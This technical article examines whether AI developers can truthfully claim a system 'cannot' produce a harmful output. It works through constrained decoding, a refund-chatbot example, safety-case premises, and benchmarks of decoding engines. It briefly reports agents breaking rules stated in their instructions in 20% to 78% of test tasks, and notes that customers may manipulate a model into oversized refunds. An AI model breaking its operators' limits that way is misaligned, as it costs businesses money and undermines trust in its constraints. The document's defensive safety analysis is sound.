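# Safety arguments that rest on restricting what an AI system can output

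## What it means to say a system cannot produce something

Some developers argue that their AI system is safe because it cannot produce a certain harmful output. This is an impossibility claim, which is stronger than saying that the output is unlikely or that the system will refuse a request for it. The claim usually rests on one of four restrictions: software blocks certain strings while the system is writing, the system may only send replies that people wrote in advance, every answer must come from a given collection of documents, or the system lacks a tool it would need to produce the output. The forbidden output is the output that the claim rules out, and the permitted set is everything that the restriction lets through.

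On 4 February 2026, .txt, a company that sells software for controlling the output of language models, published an unusually plain commercial version of the claim in Louf's *The control layer for AI*. Louf writes that the common practice of generating an output, checking it, and retrying if it fails gives a probabilistic "will not". The company's product instead applies the rules at the step where the model chooses its words. Louf argues that this gives a "cannot", because the unauthorised action is never among the options. In one example, an employee may see sales figures for the East region only, and Louf calls the model "physically incapable" of writing a database query that would expose figures for the West. In another, a refund can only be between 0 and 500 dollars. A case study on the website of JSON Schema, a standard for describing the structure of data, describes invalid outputs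 as "impossible rather than merely detectable".

Academic researchers make the same distinction as these vendors. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that if a single wrong transaction could badly harm a business, it needs to know whether it can rule certain actions out, even under attack, more than how the system usually behaves. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also distinguishes violations that are provably impossible from those that are unlikely.

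### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, or it can combine these. A tutorial by the software vendor Nanonets splits a short data record into tokens, the last of which joins the word "true" to the bracket that closes the record. The tutorial gives the size of a model's vocabulary as more than 32,000 tokens.

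*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a model continuing the words "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. This random picking is called sampling, and the program repeats it to produce a reply of any length.

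The probabilities come from scores. The model computes a score u for each token, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Each token's probability is computed from an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so no token ever has a probability of exactly zero. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95 and lowers the probability of "that" to about four in a hundred million. They write that sampling "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances".

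The exception is when a developer switches off the randomness, so that the system always picks the most probable token. The other tokens then never appear for a given input, but a different input changes the scores and may make another token the most probable. This limits the protection in a chatbot, where customers write much of the input.

A token can be excluded whatever the input only if software outside the model sets its probability to zero before the next token is drawn. This technique, which .txt sells, is called constrained decoding. The model still computes a score for the excluded token, and may rank it first, but the software discards that score. "Physically incapable" is therefore imprecise, because the impossibility belongs to the whole system and disappears if someone runs the same model without the extra software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this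 distinction between model and system, describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. One company may also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that can do two things: reply to customers in text and send refund requests. A refund request is a short record containing an order number and an amount, which the shop's payment software then carries out. The shop says that the chatbot cannot refund more than $500. Limits like this are common in business. Hong and colleagues mention a rule that refunds above $50 require approval, and point out that either an attacker or an honest mistake could break it.

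The shop's sentence is ambiguous, because people say "it can't do that" for at least four different reasons, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a system cannot produce something may mean that the model lacks the ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to show this. A red team, meaning testers who act as adversaries, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the bad outcome if nothing restrained the system. The team then designs test tasks that the system would have to master before that outcome could happen. The system must fail these tasks even after further training on them, because failure without that training might only mean that nobody asked in the right way. The claim fails for the refund assistant, since a model that can write 450 can also write 600. For other systems it has been credible, but only for a limited time. *Safety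 cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments for the most advanced systems would rely on inability, and that this reliance would end once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have since released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

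Or they may mean that the developer trained the model to decline. Jurafsky and Martin describe a last stage of training in which people compare two possible replies and mark one as accepted and the other as rejected. In their example, the question is how to embezzle money and the accepted reply is a refusal. This training shifts probabilities but removes nothing from the vocabulary, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. The developer needs tests in a wide range of circumstances and a reason to think that the behaviour will persist in use. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles. Some inputs that cause bad behaviour are too rare to turn up in testing, and users together may put far more effort into getting round a refusal than the testers did.

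A shop would more likely write the limit into the assistant's instructions and rely on the model's training to follow them. Hong and colleagues measured how well that works on three sets of test tasks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Agents given the rules only in their instructions broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. On one of the three sets, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the rate from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But improvements of this kind only make violations rarer, so they never justify saying that the system cannot break a rule.

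Another possibility is that a classifier, a second trained model that judges whether the first model's output is acceptable, catches the output afterwards. *C-SafeGen* (2026) lists many such filters, from commercial moderation services to specially trained models, and calls them "primarily reactive". The evidence for such a filter is its measured error rates, both on ordinary traffic and on outputs designed to evade it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied a stricter test. It trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, marked out regions around clusters of harmful examples, and used formal proof to check whether each classifier flagged everything inside them. In every configuration with box-shaped regions, all three failed to flag some points. A point in such a region may not match any sentence a person could type, so the result is weak evidence of how often a filter fails in practice,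 but it does count against calling this kind of filter a guarantee.

To say that a system cannot produce an output is to claim that its construction leaves no way for that output to occur. A single $501 refund disproves the claim that a system cannot refund more than $500, but a thousand clean tests do not prove it. Proving it requires examining the mechanism and showing why it works for every input. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask anyone who offers an assurance to distinguish among proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectation, and anyone who says "cannot" is claiming a proved guarantee.

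The important distinction is between exact rules applied by a program and judgements made by a trained model, which is how Hong and colleagues divide the field. Louf draws the line in a slightly wrong place, between rules that act while the model writes and checks that run afterwards. Suppose the payment software compares the amount in each request with 500 and rejects anything larger. That check runs after the model has finished, but it is as firm as a constrained decoder. Hong and colleagues found that exact rules could enforce 74% of the requirements they analysed, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks that take little compute.

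### From a claim to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operators had to argue that they met them. The offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

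Habli and colleagues report critics' objections that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise and that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. An official review raised the first concern after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also criticize AI developers for concentrating on the moment of release, whereas in other industries the safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until decommissioning.

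*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case as a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. It also sorts "cannot" claims by whether the limit is internal to the model, such as a refusal produced by training, or comes from the design around it, such as missing network access or a short list of approved tools. A refusal that comes from a filter wrapped around the model counts as a limit of design. Nearly all the impossibility claims that matter here are about design.

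For the refund assistant, the claim is "it cannot refund more than $500", and the evidence might be the decoder's settings and a record of tests. A vendor's page tends to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, which needs six premises.

1. *The developer can state the forbidden output exactly.* The claim fails here if nobody has settled whether $500 is the limit for one request, one order or one customer. Vagueness of this sort is common. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of security and safety tests for AI agents, and 85% of them stated no requirement that anyone could verify. One said "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" and left "unsafe" undefined.

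2. *The permitted set contains none of the forbidden output.* The rule may cap the number in the amount field at 500 while the shop also sells in pounds, so that a refund of 500 on a British order is worth more than $500. Louf concedes the point in substance: once the constraints are in place, the question becomes "did we specify the allowed behavior correctly?"

3. *The mechanism enforces the permitted set.* A restriction that never lets through anything outside the permitted set is sound, and a programming error could let the amount 5000 slip past one that everybody believes to be sound. .txt says that it has reproduced bugs in the structured-output software of every major provider. That is a vendor speaking of its rivals, but it makes its living from this kind of software and is in a position to find them.

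4. *Every route out of the system passes through the mechanism.* The assistant might never send a request above the limit and still promise a customer $800 in the chat. The trade outlet PYMNTS, in an article headed *Courts to Companies* (2026), reports that courts are holding businesses to what their chatbots say, so a promise in plain text may cost as much as a request to the payment software.

5. *Permitted outputs do no forbidden harm when someone combines them or acts on them.* Two refunds of $400 on the same order each respect the limit.

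6. *The deployed system is the one that somebody assessed.* An update may drop the rule, or connect the assistant to a different payment tool. Lee and colleagues warn that many applications depend on a model which an outside company maintains and may change without notice, so that the owner cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes.

The claim requires all six conditions to hold. If one fails, the safeguard may still be useful and refunds above $500 may still be very rare, but the shop can then claim only that the system seldom produces them, and it needs evidence of how often it does.

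Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every harmful action of a running program without blocking any harmless ones, provided that someone has specified the set of harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. Refund requests above a fixed amount fit these conditions well. They add that enforcing a policy exactly does not show that the policy captures what safety requires. A constrained decoder only enforces a policy, so a shop that buys one still has to decide what to forbid, find other ways the system could pay out money or make promises, and notice when the system changes.

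## How constrained decoding rules out strings

Of the four kinds of restriction, constrained decoding has the clearest argument, because a short mathematical proof shows that, for a suitable rule, the decoder produces only permitted outputs. The proof does not show which permitted output the system will produce. For example, software that blocks a $5,000 refund can also make a mistaken $500 refund more likely.

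### The algorithm

The software needs a rule that separates permitted strings from all others. It also needs a parser, a program that reads text from left to right and keeps track of its position in the rule. To produce each token, the system goes through these steps:

1. The parser reads the text so far and updates its state.
2. From that state the software works out the mask, which is the list of tokens allowed next.
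3. The model computes its usual score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The software replaces the score of every token outside the mask with minus infinity, which the softmax formula turns into a probability of exactly zero.
5. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 (renormalisation).
6. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 1. It stops when it draws the end marker, a special token that closes the output.

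If p(v | x) is the model's probability for token v after the text x, and M(x) is the mask, the new probability is

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ_{w in M(x)} p(w | x) for v in M(x), and 0 for every other token.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of which tokens the mask allows. A token v is allowed after the text so far, x, if some further text y exists such that x, v and y together form a permitted string. The end marker is allowed only if x is already a permitted string. The algorithm therefore ensures at every step that the text can still be completed as a permitted string.

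*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for constraining generated programs, illustrates this with a model that must write a sum of odd integers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", the software must block another "+", because that would make the even number 2 a term in the sum. It can allow another "2", because the output could still become "1+221", which is legal.

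Computing the mask quickly is hard because the simplest method runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000. Their method does most of the analysis before generation starts, and computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, a common format for data records. Some engines save time by approximating the mask, which can let invalid tokens through.

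### Writing the rule

The simplest way to write a rule is a regular expression, a pattern in which [0-9] stands for any one digit, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes the item before it optional. The refund limit from the previous section looks like this:

500|[1-4][0-9][0-9]|[1-9]?[0-9]

The pattern matches the 501 whole numbers from 0 to 500, without leading zeros. Software can convert such a pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. If every digit is a separate token, the masks are as follows.

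| Text so far | Tokens in the mask |
|---|---|
| nothing | any digit |
| 0 | end marker |
| 1 to 9 | any digit, end marker |
| 10 to 49 | any digit, end marker |
| 50 | 0, end marker |
| 51 to 99 | end marker |
| 100 to 500 | end marker |

Suppose that the model would write 5000 without the mask. The mask allows the 5 and the first two zeros. After "500", the model might give another zero a probability of 0.97 and the end marker 0.001, but the mask allows only the end marker, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. The system then sends a request for $500. Constrained decoding has prevented a request for $5,000, but nothing in the process ensures that $500 is the right amount. If the customer's order cost $40, the shop has made a wrong payment that its rule permits.

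Real vocabularies also contain tokens of several digits. The test is the same, so a single token "5000" is illegal from the start.

A finite automaton cannot check that brackets match when they may nest to any depth, because its memory is fixed and the number of open brackets has no limit. A context-free grammar can express this requirement because it is a set of rules that may refer to themselves, such as "an expression is a number, or an expression in brackets". Its parser keeps a stack of unfinished items. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) reports that the Outlines engine works from regular expressions, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars.

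Developers who want JSON seldom write either by hand. They write a JSON Schema, which lists a record's fields with their types and limits, and the software translates it. The shop's schema would require the amount to be an integer from 0 to 500.

The rule can also change while the system runs. A fixed grammar can require a column name in a database query, but it doesn't list the columns that exist. In *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small model filled in that name freely, and all 90 of its queries named a column that was not in the database. The paper's software rebuilds that part of the grammar during generation from the actual list of columns, so the model can only choose a column that exists. A shop could use the same technique to cap each refund at the price of the order. That would prevent many of the wrong payments that a flat $500 limit allows, but a customer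 owed $10 on a $40 order could still receive $40.

### Why the guarantee holds for any model

Nagy and colleagues define soundness and completeness separately for the monitor and for the decoder as a whole. The monitor checks whether unfinished text can still be completed into a permitted string. It is sound if every text it accepts can be completed this way, and complete if it accepts every text that can. The decoder is sound, in the sense already given, if it never outputs a string that isn't permitted, and complete if it has a nonzero probability of returning each permitted string.

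*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a short proof of soundness, meaning that any output that ends with the end marker is in the permitted set. Generation starts from an empty text, which can be extended to a permitted string, and each step adds only a token that keeps such an extension possible. The mask allows the end marker only when the text is already a permitted string.

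This argument doesn't depend on the model's scores, so it holds for any model, prompt and temperature, including an attacker's prompt and a model trained to misbehave.

Nagy and colleagues show that a decoder can be sound even if its monitor is faulty. Their general algorithm checks the finished string against the rule before returning it, so the decoder is sound if that check is sound. If the monitor wrongly accepts text that has no legal completion, the system may waste time extending it, but the final check still prevents it from returning a forbidden string.

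Completeness is harder to achieve. A system that always takes the most probable token returns only one string for each input, so it cannot be complete in the strict sense. Nagy and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, which requires the constrained decoder to be able to return every valid output that the unconstrained decoder could, with at least the same probability. They prove that a complete monitor meets this standard under two common sampling methods, which draw only from the most probable tokens. For some rules, no monitor can be both sound and complete, such as the rule that a program in a subset of TypeScript must contain no type errors (for example, using a word in place of a number).

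Zhang and colleagues state that the proof covers only what the decoder can emit, not whether generation finishes or what the output means. A system that runs out of space may return an incomplete string, and a string in the right form may still carry a forbidden message.

### What happens to the remaining probabilities

Blocking some strings changes how often the others appear. In an example adapted from Alpay and Senturk, a rule permits only "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.1, and it always stops once it has a permitted string. Without the constraint, it produces "a" 60% of the time, "ba" 4% of the time and an invalid string 36% of the time.

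The mask allows both first tokens, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. After "b" it allows only "a", whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1, so the system now writes "ba" 40% of the time.

One might have expected the constrained system to behave like the original model with its invalid outputs thrown away. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. It would give "ba" a probability of 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%. Alpay and Senturk express the difference in a formula. Let h(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model, starting from text x, ends with a permitted string. Correct conditioning requires

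p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x).

Masking leaves out the factor h. In the example, h is 1 after "a" and only 0.1 after "b", but masking allows both tokens without adjusting for this difference. The two methods give the same token probabilities at a given step only if h is the same for every allowed token.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. Its rule permits 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings of zeros and ones, each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

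If "ba" is a harmful output that the rule permits, the mask has made it ten times as common as it was with no constraint. This complicates Louf's case against generating, checking and retrying. With an exact check, retrying excludes invalid outputs as reliably as a mask does, and it produces "ba" 6.25% of the time, because discarding invalid outputs conditions the model's distribution on validity. However, a model that rarely writes valid text may need many attempts, and a system with a fixed number of attempts may return nothing.

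The refund assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose a customer is owed $50 and the model is about to write "50.00", but the pattern does not allow a decimal point after "50". As an invented example, the model might give the decimal point a probability of 0.95, the end marker 0.03 and another zero 0.02. The decoder excludes the decimal point and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, so the shop pays $500 in two cases out of five. A pattern that allowed cents would avoid the problem, and an instruction to write whole dollars might too.

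Exact correction requires adding up the probabilities of every legal continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Its alternative is to train the model with the mask on, so that the model adapts to the rule. Özgü and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small program to estimate, from the parser's state, how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid finish. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A method based on repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than masking. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask already allows, so the guarantee still holds.

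*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) finds that the distortion is likely to be serious when only a small share of the model's probability falls on legal tokens. The smaller that share at each step, the more the mask changes the remaining probabilities, and the effect accumulates over the length of the output. The software already computes this share for its rescaling, so a developer could log it and look for steps where the rule excludes tokens the model was likely to produce.

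### When constraints help and when they hurt

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on correctness and reached conclusions that at first seem opposed.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues compared ordinary generation with a decoder that enforces TypeScript's type rules. They ran six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming problems, ten times at each of three temperatures, producing about 100,000 programs. Without the constraint, the models wrote more programs that passed all their tests in every setting but two, where the difference was not statistically significant. Qwen-2.5-32B, the best of the six, passed on 82.3% of one problem set without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

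The decoder was stricter than TypeScript. For example, it did not let a program call a function defined further down. In one problem, the natural solution called a helper named isPalindrome before defining it. The decoder blocked the name after "is", and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it hit the time or length limit. Training the models to satisfy the decoder's rules helped, and Qwen's gap on the same problem set shrank from 10 percentage points to 4.4.

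Biagiola and colleagues then used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a complete grammar. They gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, and counted how many outputs matched the reference exactly. They repeated the test with a grammar that forbade the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't change what a TOML file means.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Space before "=" forbidden |
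|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest. Forbidding one space caused 97% of the largest model's attempts to run out of time or length. Forbidding comments did not harm any of the three models' results, even though it sounds like a bigger change.

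In October, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argued in *Constrained Decoding* that much of the harm to performance reported in earlier work came from using different prompts for constrained and unconstrained runs. They tested eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on arithmetic, competition mathematics and letter puzzles, using the same prompt and expected format with and without the constraint. Constrained decoding then matched or beat ordinary generation when it enforced the answer's format and ruled out impossible answers.

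Most of the gain came from ruling out impossible answers. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names. When Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, enforcing the JSON format left its accuracy at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In a typical error that this corrected, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning and then answered "oya". Constraints on the reasoning gave mixed results. Making the model start with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6%.

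Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given prompt and line of reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer if the rule permits that answer. The probability of a permitted string under the mask is its original probability divided by the share of probability on legal tokens at each step. Those shares are never more than 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. The proof doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so it applies equally to a permitted wrong answer, such as a wrong refund of $500.

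The condition that the rule must permit the correct answer explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. The TypeScript decoder excluded many of the correct programs that the models were most likely to write. When Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints, 4,231 of its programs compiled, but 982 of those would have failed the decoder's check. A cautious developer may therefore do harm by making a rule stricter than the task requires. The stricter rule doesn't weaken the impossibility claim, but the permitted outputs may be wrong more often. Neither study tested the leading commercial models, so it is unclear how much this matters for them.

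In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten others, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still conveyed the right verdict for 85.8% of reviews, compared with 94.6% when it could use any words. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering. It would be a failure for someone who wanted to keep the model from revealing the verdict, although the researchers had chosen the ten words to express the two verdicts.

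### Models that write out of order

The algorithm above is designed for models that generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order, so checking each position separately no longer works. Dang and Ermon give the example of a rule that permits only valid numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is allowed in either position, but a model that fills both positions at once can produce "..".

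For rules written as finite automata, one method samples jointly from the model's predictions for all positions, restricted to sequences that the automaton accepts. This makes the guarantee as firm as it is for ordinary models. On a test of software tool calls, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0% under random sampling and added less than 5% to the running time.

Context-free grammars are harder to enforce. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that treats a gap as able to hold any number of tokens. In C, that method could accept a closing bracket that leaves room for only one token inside a "for" statement, where the grammar needs at least two semicolons. The paper's own method fills the blanks in a few likely ways and accepts a new token only if a parser finds that at least one of the results can still become a valid program.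 This raised the share of syntactically valid outputs to almost 100% in nearly all the paper's tests. Because this is a measured rate and not a guarantee, a developer who wants to claim that a system cannot output invalid text would still have to check each finished output and withhold any that fail.

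## Where real decoders fall short of their specification

The soundness proof takes the rule as given. In practice, a developer writes a JSON Schema, and the engine (the program that computes the masks) first translates it into a grammar. If the translation drops a condition, the decoder can enforce the grammar perfectly and still let through output that the schema forbids. Such a decoder is under-constrained. A decoder is over-constrained if its grammar blocks output that the schema allows.

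Premise 3 (the mechanism enforces the permitted set) therefore depends on the translation and on what the surrounding service does when generation stops early. Some failures give the developer an error or a warning, but others are silent, and the forbidden output looks like any other output.

### What the providers promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers constrained decoding to its customers. Its current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises responses that match the customer's schema but lists three exceptions.

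If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal overrides the schema, so the reply may be ordinary text. The service still returns its usual success code, but marks the reply as a refusal in a separate field. If the reply reaches the token limit, it may break off in the middle of a record, which the same field also indicates. Both failures go unnoticed unless the customer's software reads that field.

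The remaining exception is that when a schema gives a list of permitted values (an enum), Claude may return one of them with different capitalisation. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the output contains "Conversation Topic 3". The response finishes normally, with no error or other mark. Anthropic advises customers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values. The changed capitalisation would rarely do harm, but by the strict definition the decoder is unsound, because it can return a string outside the permitted set.

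The refund limit runs into a larger gap. The shop's schema sets it with the keywords minimum and maximum, and Anthropic's decoder supports neither. What happens to the limit depends on how the shop sends the schema:

- If the shop sends the schema directly, the service rejects it with an error.
- Most of the helper functions in Anthropic's software libraries delete the limit from the schema and write it into the field's description. The decoder then allows any integer, and the model sees a note giving the maximum. Some helpers afterwards check the response against the original schema, which would catch a refund of $600.
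- One helper for the TypeScript language, jsonSchemaOutputFormat, alters the schema in the same way by default but does not check the response. A refund of $600 would pass without any warning.
- The Java library normally rejects the unsupported limit on the developer's own machine, before it sends anything.

The TypeScript helper turns a rule that the developer wrote as a constraint into an instruction. Hong and colleagues' agents, which were given their rules only as instructions, broke them in at least a fifth of tasks. Claude may do far better, but the shop is still relying on the model's behaviour and can't say that the decoder makes a larger refund impossible.

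The shop could probably avoid the problem by listing all 501 amounts as an enum, since Anthropic supports enums of numbers. A list that long might exceed the service's limits on grammar size, but the service would then return an error.

The guarantee also covers only part of what Claude writes. A schema for the reply does not apply to calls to outside tools, so the shop must turn on a separate "strict" setting for its refund tool. A single request can include at most 20 strict tools, so if a request includes 30 tools, at least ten have no guarantee that their arguments will fit the schema. Anthropic recommends reserving the setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems and relying on Claude's "natural adherence" for simpler ones.

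OpenAI documents a similar feature that does support minimum and maximum, so its decoder could enforce the $500 limit as written. However, it supports neither keyword for fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. If the shop fine-tuned its model and kept the same schema in strict mode, the service would return an error, which is inconvenient but safe. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field and warns that a token limit or a content filter can cut a reply short.

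*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of schema errors in nine language models, notes that structured-output services differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. A safety case therefore needs more than the statement "we use structured outputs" to show that anything enforces the limit on outputs.

### What an early benchmark found

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, January 2025) compared six systems on 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. Four were open engines (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar), and two were the commercial services of OpenAI and Google. All six have changed since, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

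Geng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without rejecting it or crashing. It has empirical coverage if its output in the experiment is also valid. It has true coverage if its constraints permit exactly the records that the schema permits. An impossibility claim needs at least the part of true coverage that blocks invalid records. The researchers could not measure true coverage directly, because a schema may permit infinitely many records.

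They also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories, most covering a single feature of the language. Each test pairs a schema with records marked valid or invalid. To pass, an engine must be able to generate every valid record and block every invalid one. The table combines both experiments. Its first two columns cover 1,240 difficult schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the others count the categories in which each failure occurred at least once.

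| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compile errors | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar seldom rejected a schema, but in 38 categories it accepted at least one that it did not fully enforce. The other engines rejected schemas more often. This makes Outlines look better in the last column, because an engine that rejects a schema can't let through output that breaks it. The 3% for Outlines came mainly from runs that exceeded the time limit, and such failures are easy to notice. OpenAI's service was the most cautious, accepting only 9% of the difficult schemas, and its output was valid for practically all of those.

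Geng and colleagues published the benchmark through the Guidance project's code repository, so they had an interest in how Guidance ranked. The counts are still informative because the test suite is independent of the project.

### How a good model hides a weak decoder

The researchers point out that an under-constrained engine leaves compliance to the model, which may write valid output anyway. A high score can therefore be misleading. On their set of 1,707 schemas for simple function calls, a small model with no constraint produced valid output for 90%, while XGrammar scored 93%. On the difficult GitHub schemas, the same unconstrained model did so for only 13%.

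A test that counts valid outputs therefore measures the model and the decoder together, and a better model makes faults in the decoder harder to detect. The refund assistant might send thousands of correct requests through a decoder that had discarded the $500 limit. The missing limit would matter only when the model tried to refund more than $500, perhaps because an order was unusual or a customer had manipulated the model.

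The same difficulty affects the evidence for newer engines. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to XGrammar that prepares grammars for tool calls more than six times faster. It reports that whenever a model made a tool call, the arguments matched the schema. For Llama-3.1-70B, the engine raised the share of schema-valid calls from 52% to 100%, and the share of correct calls from 46% to 86%. These are large practical gains, but the test did not check whether the engine would have blocked invalid records that the models never attempted. *XGrammar-2* uses JSONSchemaBench only to measure speed, and states that the new engine keeps the constraint semantics of the old one. The speedup is therefore no reason to think that the earlier gaps have closed.

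XGrammar also rejects some schemas with an error, so the developer at least knows that the constraint is missing. *STAGE* (2026), a study of how models turn text into JSON, ran XGrammar inside vLLM, a program for serving language models. XGrammar failed to compile 53 of the 851 test schemas because they used unsupported keywords, such as multipleOf, which requires a number to be a multiple of a given value.

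### Why exact enforcement is expensive

Engines take shortcuts partly because some simple rules need very large grammars. JSON lets a record's fields appear in any order, so a parser has to keep track of which required fields the model has already written. Each combination leaves a different set of fields still to be written, so a finite automaton needs a separate state for each one. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a record with k required fields in any order needs at least 2^k states, which is more than a million for 20 fields. A context-free grammar also grows exponentially.

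Many engine developers avoid this by fixing the order of fields. Anthropic's service writes required fields first, then optional ones, and OpenAI's follows the order in the schema. These decoders forbid some outputs that JSON Schema allows. The impossibility claim still holds, but the restriction can make the output worse, as it did with the TypeScript decoder.

In a test of tool calls, Cao and colleagues found that a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, was right 37% of the time when it had to write the fields in a fixed order and 82% of the time when it could write them in any order. A model that writes from left to right may lose much less from a fixed order. A grammar that allowed every order would be enormous, so their engine keeps a separate record of the fields written so far and checks it during generation.

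### Tokens that cross grammar symbols

A grammar is a set of rules about symbols such as digits, quotation marks and closing braces, but a model's tokens do not follow the same boundaries. A token can be a whole symbol, several symbols, the start of a symbol, or a string that crosses from one symbol into the next (Collura, Tit and colleagues, *Stay Within Your Bounds*, 2026).

Suppose that a refund request contains a smaller record with the customer's details, and the model proposes a token made of two closing braces. The first brace closes the customer's details. The second closes the whole request, which is legal only if the request already contains its amount. The engine must check both braces and track which fields the request still lacks. Checking only the first brace would leave the engine under-constrained, and it could send a request with no amount. Banning every token that crosses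 a boundary would prevent this error but also block a natural way of writing a valid record.

XGrammar and its successor sort tokens into three groups for each position in the grammar: those they can accept in advance, those they can reject in advance, and those they must check during generation, when the full context is available. Most tokens fall into the first two groups. This method can be exact, but it adds another place where a programming error could make the mask differ from the grammar.

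### Legal beginnings that never end

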